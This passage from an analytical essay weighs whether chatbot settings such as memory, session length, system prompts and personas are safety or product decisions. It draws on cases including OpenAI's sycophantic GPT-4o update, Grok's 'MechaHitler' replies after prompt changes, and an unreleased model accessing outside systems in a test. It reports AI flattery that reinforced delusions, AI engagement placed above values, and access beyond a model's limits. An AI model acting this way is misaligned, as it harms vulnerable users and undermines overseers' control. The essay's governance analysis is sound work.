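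Adults can also reasonably expect to choose their own companions. OpenAI's staff argued about this in 2020, when the companion app Replika ran on its technology and many Replika users fell in love with their chatbots. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that some employees thought adults should be free to do what they wanted. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, thought the arrangement was risky. She had tested the model with questions about eating disorders and suicide, and it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together.

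Reani and colleagues distinguish overrides that block serious harm from defaults that keep an assistant warm and humanlike even when the user has asked for distance. A company that enforces such defaults takes a legitimate choice away from its users, and calling the restriction "safety" does not make it protective.

A wide definition of safety could also distract from catastrophic risks. A team that has to approve every greeting has less time to check whether a model can help someone build a weapon. The experts who led the drafting of the *Safety & Security Chapter* of the EU's Code of Practice also wanted a narrow scope. In a statement published with the chapter, they said they expected its rules to cover only about 5 to 15 companies, and asked the European Commission to apply them only to risks specific to the most advanced capabilities.

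The worry about lost focus is a good reason to give chatbot behaviour its own safety staff and budget, but a weaker reason to let product teams make decisions that no one can overrule.

### Arguments for treating them as safety matters

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, has long argued that safety is a property of the whole system and that accidents can happen even when every part works as designed. In the companion app, accurate notes, a responsive model and unlimited sessions could together reinforce a delusion without any component failing.

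*AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in AI as Normal Technology, applies similar reasoning to AI. Their main example is a phishing email, which tricks someone into opening a harmful link. The email may look like ordinary business correspondence, and the model that writes it has no access to the page behind the link. The model could be made to refuse all such requests only if it refused to write emails at all. Defences therefore must be mostly outside the model, for example in software that scans incoming mail.

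Narayanan and Kapoor limit this argument mainly to misuse. They think it applies less strongly to accidents, and they say studying the model makes sense when the danger is that people rely on bad advice. Their essay therefore only partly supports treating a companion app's settings as safety matters. The experiments on memory and long conversations support this more strongly, because they changed the model's conditions while keeping the model fixed.

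*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that many protections belong in the system or its setting but argues that others belong in the model. This seems right for chatbots. Snover's *AI Safety Is a Category Error* describes a system that can output only "HotDog" or "Not HotDog", which makes it harmless however capable its model is. A companion app cannot limit its output so tightly, so the model's behaviour still matters.

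Users cannot easily protect themselves from deployment conditions they rarely see, and the company that sets those conditions may earn more when people talk for longer. Krueger told the New York Times that training chatbots to keep people coming back was risky, and that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

### A product choice with a safety veto

Under a third arrangement, product teams choose the settings and a separate safety team can reject them. This keeps decisions with the people who know the product while giving the safety team a reason to look for harm. It works only if the safety team has its own evidence and everyone knows what happens when the two teams disagree.

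OpenAI adopted a clear rule of this kind for its research systems in August 2026, after an unreleased model accessed outside systems during a test. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that if staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a security alert is a false alarm, the company halts the process that triggered it. Because the halt is automatic, nobody has to persuade anyone else to stop the work. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring would add about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. It is harder to write such a rule for deciding whether a chatbot has become too flattering.

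### OpenAI's sycophantic update

Before releasing its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, OpenAI had evidence from automated tests, ordinary users and its own specialists. The specialists' assessments were the least favourable.

Engineers had made many versions of the update, kept a handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety, and given these to some users. A version known internally as HH did best. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it each day, according to four employees. Return rates had become an important measure for the product team, led by Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT.

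OpenAI already had some reason to be careful with that measure. In autumn 2024, its researchers and a team at MIT had surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used it for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely people may use ChatGPT more, so this does not show that heavy use caused the problems, but frequent use is still poor evidence that a version is good for people.

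Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, tried HH and thought it felt wrong because it did too much to keep conversations going and exaggerated its praise of users. OpenAI overruled the team's warning, but accounts differ on how specific that warning was. OpenAI says that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

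By either account, OpenAI had no test that could settle the matter. Its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, and some of its researchers were studying emotional reliance. But OpenAI did not measure sycophancy as part of its release process, although its competitor Anthropic had developed a way to measure it in 2022.

Users complained as soon as OpenAI released HH. When one of them mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI later concluded that several changes had probably combined to make the model sycophantic. The changes, which made better use of feedback, memory and fresher data, may together have weakened the main training signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Each had looked beneficial alone, so reviewing them separately would not have revealed the problem.

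The rollback was partly a product decision. OpenAI returned to GG, a version from late March. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, soon acknowledged that GG had also been too sycophantic, but going back further would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

On 2 May, OpenAI promised to let personality problems block a launch, and to act on testers' impressions even if user trials looked good. It also planned to add sycophancy tests and sometimes run an early trial with volunteers.

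GPT-5, released that August, was less validating and pushed back against delusions. Psychiatrists at Stanford University and the group Common Sense Media found that it recognised mental health problems better than GPT-4o but still missed harmful patterns that developed over many exchanges. Some users found it cold and felt they had lost a friend. In October, Altman said that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health issues, and the company let customers choose personalities such as "friendly" and "quirky".

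The same month, Turley declared a "Code Orange". According to four employees, he wrote that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. This shows that commercial pressure on the chatbot's personality was strong again within six months. It does not show that OpenAI broke its promise, because a friendlier chatbot could still pass a sycophancy test.

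The episode partly supports the product view, because a team that worked on the product noticed the problem first. HH had passed the safety tests, so giving the decision to the safety team as it then worked would probably have changed nothing. A veto would have helped only if it covered personality and someone could use it without a failed test. But user preference, the strongest evidence on the product side, favoured HH.

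### Grok and its system prompt

xAI's chatbot Grok replies publicly to posts on the social network X, which makes its failures unusually visible. Early on 14 May 2025, it began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI blamed a change to the system prompt that broke its internal policies. The company admitted that someone had circumvented its review process for prompts, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) recounts, and promised more checks. It also published the prompts. The Decoder (2025) notes that xAI had given the same kind of explanation for an incident in February.

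A worse failure followed late on 7 July, when an update to the code surrounding Grok accidentally restored some old instructions. Over the next 16 hours, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", until xAI switched off its replies.

xAI looked for the cause by testing which lines in the instructions produced the behaviour. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the lines it identified. They told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and "keep it engaging". According to xAI, these lines led Grok to put engagement above its values in some cases, and to reinforce hate speech that was already in a thread.

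The prompt was probably not the only cause. On 12 July Elon Musk, who owns xAI, wrote that he had spent several hours trying to fix the problem through the system prompt, but that there was too much "garbage" in the underlying model (Maginative, 2025). In NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), Patrick Hall of George Washington University said the toxic replies did not surprise him, because developers initially train language models on unfiltered text from the internet.

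Tools contributed to later problems. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that when someone asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme. When asked for its opinion, it searched for what Musk or xAI had said on the subject. xAI changed the prompts again, but the behaviour had come from the model, the search tool and the instructions together.

Both failures are good evidence that a prompt edit can be a safety decision, and they show that a review rule is not enough. In May, someone bypassed the review, so the software should have refused any prompt without a recorded approval. In July, the harmful lines returned through a code update, which a review of deliberate prompt edits could easily miss. After every such update, a company would have to test the complete instructions that reach the model. xAI could remove the lines quickly, but by then Turkey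 had blocked some of Grok's content and Poland had announced that it would report the company to the European Commission.

### What company safety frameworks cover

Large AI developers publish safety frameworks that explain when they would add protections or hold back a model. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published one by December 2025. Character.AI and Replika are not among them. The frameworks rely mainly on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that require stronger precautions.

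OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that improve themselves. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a risk qualifies for tracking only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. A sycophantic AI companion probably wouldn't count as severe in the framework's sense, because it harms people one at a time.

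The same version removed persuasion from the framework. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through the Model Spec, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna of the research organisation RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a wider social and regulatory issue, or as part of its usage rules.

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its obligations under California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. It covers risks of severe harm, on roughly the scale that SB 53 calls catastrophic. These include harmful manipulation, but mainly influence campaigns and election interference. OpenAI thinks that monitoring after release often suits these risks better than testing before it, which is sensible for behaviour that depends on conditions of use. But the company calls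 its approach to manipulation exploratory and has not defined risk levels for it, though it has for cyberattacks, so it is unclear what result would stop a release.

The Code itself is somewhat broader. It applies to models, but under the European Commission's text, companies should consider the surrounding software and the computing power available in use, where these are reasonably foreseeable. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) describes the Code as a compromise between people who wanted to focus on extreme risks and people who also wanted to cover fundamental rights. The Code's four named risks mostly reflect the first group's concerns, although an appendix also mentions public health.

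The Code's rules on incidents cover more than the risks it names. A company that has signed must report to the EU's AI Office within 10 days of learning that its model was involved in a death, and within 15 days for serious harm to someone's mental or physical health. It may therefore have to report the death of a single user of an AI companion, even though its safety framework never required it to assess the companion's personality.

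The table shows how these frameworks would probably apply to the main deployment conditions.

| Condition | When a safety framework would probably cover it | Who decides otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Tools and reasoning effort | They increase a dangerous ability, such as hacking | Product teams and app companies |
| Safeguards | They keep a catastrophic risk at an acceptable level | Product and policy teams |
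| System prompt | An edit weakens those safeguards | Product teams, within the company's behaviour rules |
| Memory | It makes an agent harder to control | Product teams |
| Session length | Long runs make an agent harder to control | Product teams |
| Persona | It helps someone manipulate the public on a large scale | Product teams and usage policies |

Most of the settings that matter to a lonely or deluded user are therefore in the right-hand column. OpenAI's promise about personality covers part of this gap, but it applies to launches and barely addresses a setting that becomes harmful months later.

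### Who owns, checks and oversees the risk

The Code also describes how a company should divide responsibility for systemic risks. It names four roles and gives examples of who could hold them:

- **Ownership.** Executives who run research or products, such as a head of product, manage the risks their work creates.
- **Support and monitoring.** Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, assesses the risks and checks how the owners manage them. In larger companies, this person must not also run research or product development.
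- **Oversight.** A committee of the board, or a similar independent body, supervises the whole process.
- **Assurance.** An internal auditor or similar person tells the board whether the process is adequate, with help from outside auditors where appropriate.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) focuses on this division of roles because it finds the greatest need for clarification there. The study interprets the Code in light of its purpose and related law, compares it with good practice in other safety-critical industries, and gives companies a checklist. It was published on 28 October, more than a year after the Code appeared, when companies evidently still needed an explanation of who should do what.

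The division could work well for chatbots. If OpenAI had used it for GPT-4o's personality, Turley could have owned the risk, and an executive with no responsibility for user numbers could have received Model Behavior's comments directly. The Code also requires companies to give people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power. A risk officer who sees only the product team's summary of a user trial would struggle to question it.

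The Code does not expressly give the risk officer a veto. It requires companies to base decisions to proceed on whether systemic risks are acceptable (Future of Life Institute, *Indicator Risk Governance*, 2025), but product executives could still make the final decision. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that companies' own documents do not make clear who makes that decision. Most use phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development. The median score for having a dedicated risk executive was 0%, and only Anthropic, at 75%, had documented much of such a role. These results predate August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, so practice may have improved.

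An auditor would be useful even without a veto. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) notes that internal audit is already standard in listed companies, financial services and public institutions. An auditor could not have judged whether HH was too flattering, but could have checked whether the company recorded its testers' objections, who overruled them and why.

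### Four criteria for sorting decisions

The Code's roles apply only to systemic risks, so a company needs another way to decide which everyday settings require a safety veto. Four questions would help:

- **Severity.** How badly could the setting harm someone, and how many people does it reach?
- **Visibility.** Could an ordinary user tell that it is affecting the conversation?
- **Reversibility.** Can the user or the company undo both the setting and its effects?
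- **Conflict of interest.** Does the team that chooses the setting benefit from the riskier option?

A workable rule is to give the safety team a veto when the possible harm is severe and at least one of the other questions also has a worrying answer. Product teams can decide the rest. A new colour scheme would never need a safety review, and a change from long responses to short ones would need one only if tests showed that it affected the system's responses in a crisis.

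| Decision | Severity | Visibility | Reversibility | Conflict of interest | Suggested arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory on by default | High for some users | Low | Partial, because summaries can outlast deleted notes | Strong, because personal service keeps customers | Safety team approves the default and what the system may store |
| Session limit | High for some users | High | Easy to change | Strong, because longer use can bring revenue | Safety team sets a maximum, and product team chooses within it |
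| System prompt edit | From none to high | Low | Quick to undo, but its effects may last | Depends on the edit | Automatic tests for every edit, and a veto over tone, engagement and crisis instructions |
| Companion persona | High for some users | Users see the character but may not notice its influence | Poor once users are attached | Strong | Safety team approves it before launch, with a plan for withdrawing it |

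All four decisions involve the safety team in some way, which is what critics of a wide definition fear. The workload is manageable if the team approves a range of settings and reviews only requests to go outside it. Product staff could then try any session limit up to the approved maximum, or any tone similar to those already tested, without asking permission.

The law limits companies' freedom to make these decisions. New York has banned several persona features for children, and a court may treat any of the four settings as a design defect, whichever team chose it.

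### When the criteria conflict

New system prompt instructions need a review before release because they can reach every user within minutes, even though they are easy to reverse. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in late 2025. An edit that seriously harmed one user in a million would harm 800 people if it reached them all, and a trial with a few thousand users would almost certainly miss the harm. In an emergency, staff can still return to tested instructions immediately.

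Adults can see how long a conversation has lasted and may have good reasons to continue, which counts against a strict limit on session length. But they cannot see that a model's safeguards are weakening, and the company may gain if they continue. This favours a maximum session length based on test results, with an easy way to continue in a fresh session.

Companion personas create the hardest conflict. The strongest argument for treating them as a product decision is respect for a user's open choice of a romantic companion. Yet users can become attached, which can make it much harder to leave, and withdrawing the persona can itself cause harm. People grieved when Chinese companies removed their companions, and some ChatGPT users felt a similar loss when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o. Product teams often release a feature, watch the results and remove it if it fails. That method suits personas poorly,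 so most of the checking has to happen before launch.

Memory can contribute to severe harm whether it is on or off, so restricting it by default is not necessarily safer. A safety team would also have its own conflict of interest, because colleagues would probably blame it for an injury but not for a useful feature that never appeared. The team may therefore restrict memory more than users would want if they knew the risks.

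Publishing the reasons for these decisions would help counter both teams' biases. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that companies make value judgements when they define "safe" or decide when to stop testing, but do not have to disclose them as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without dictating them. For memory, a company could state who approved the default, what evidence they used and which objections they rejected. Outsiders could then see whether the company turned memory on because it helped users or because it kept them coming back.
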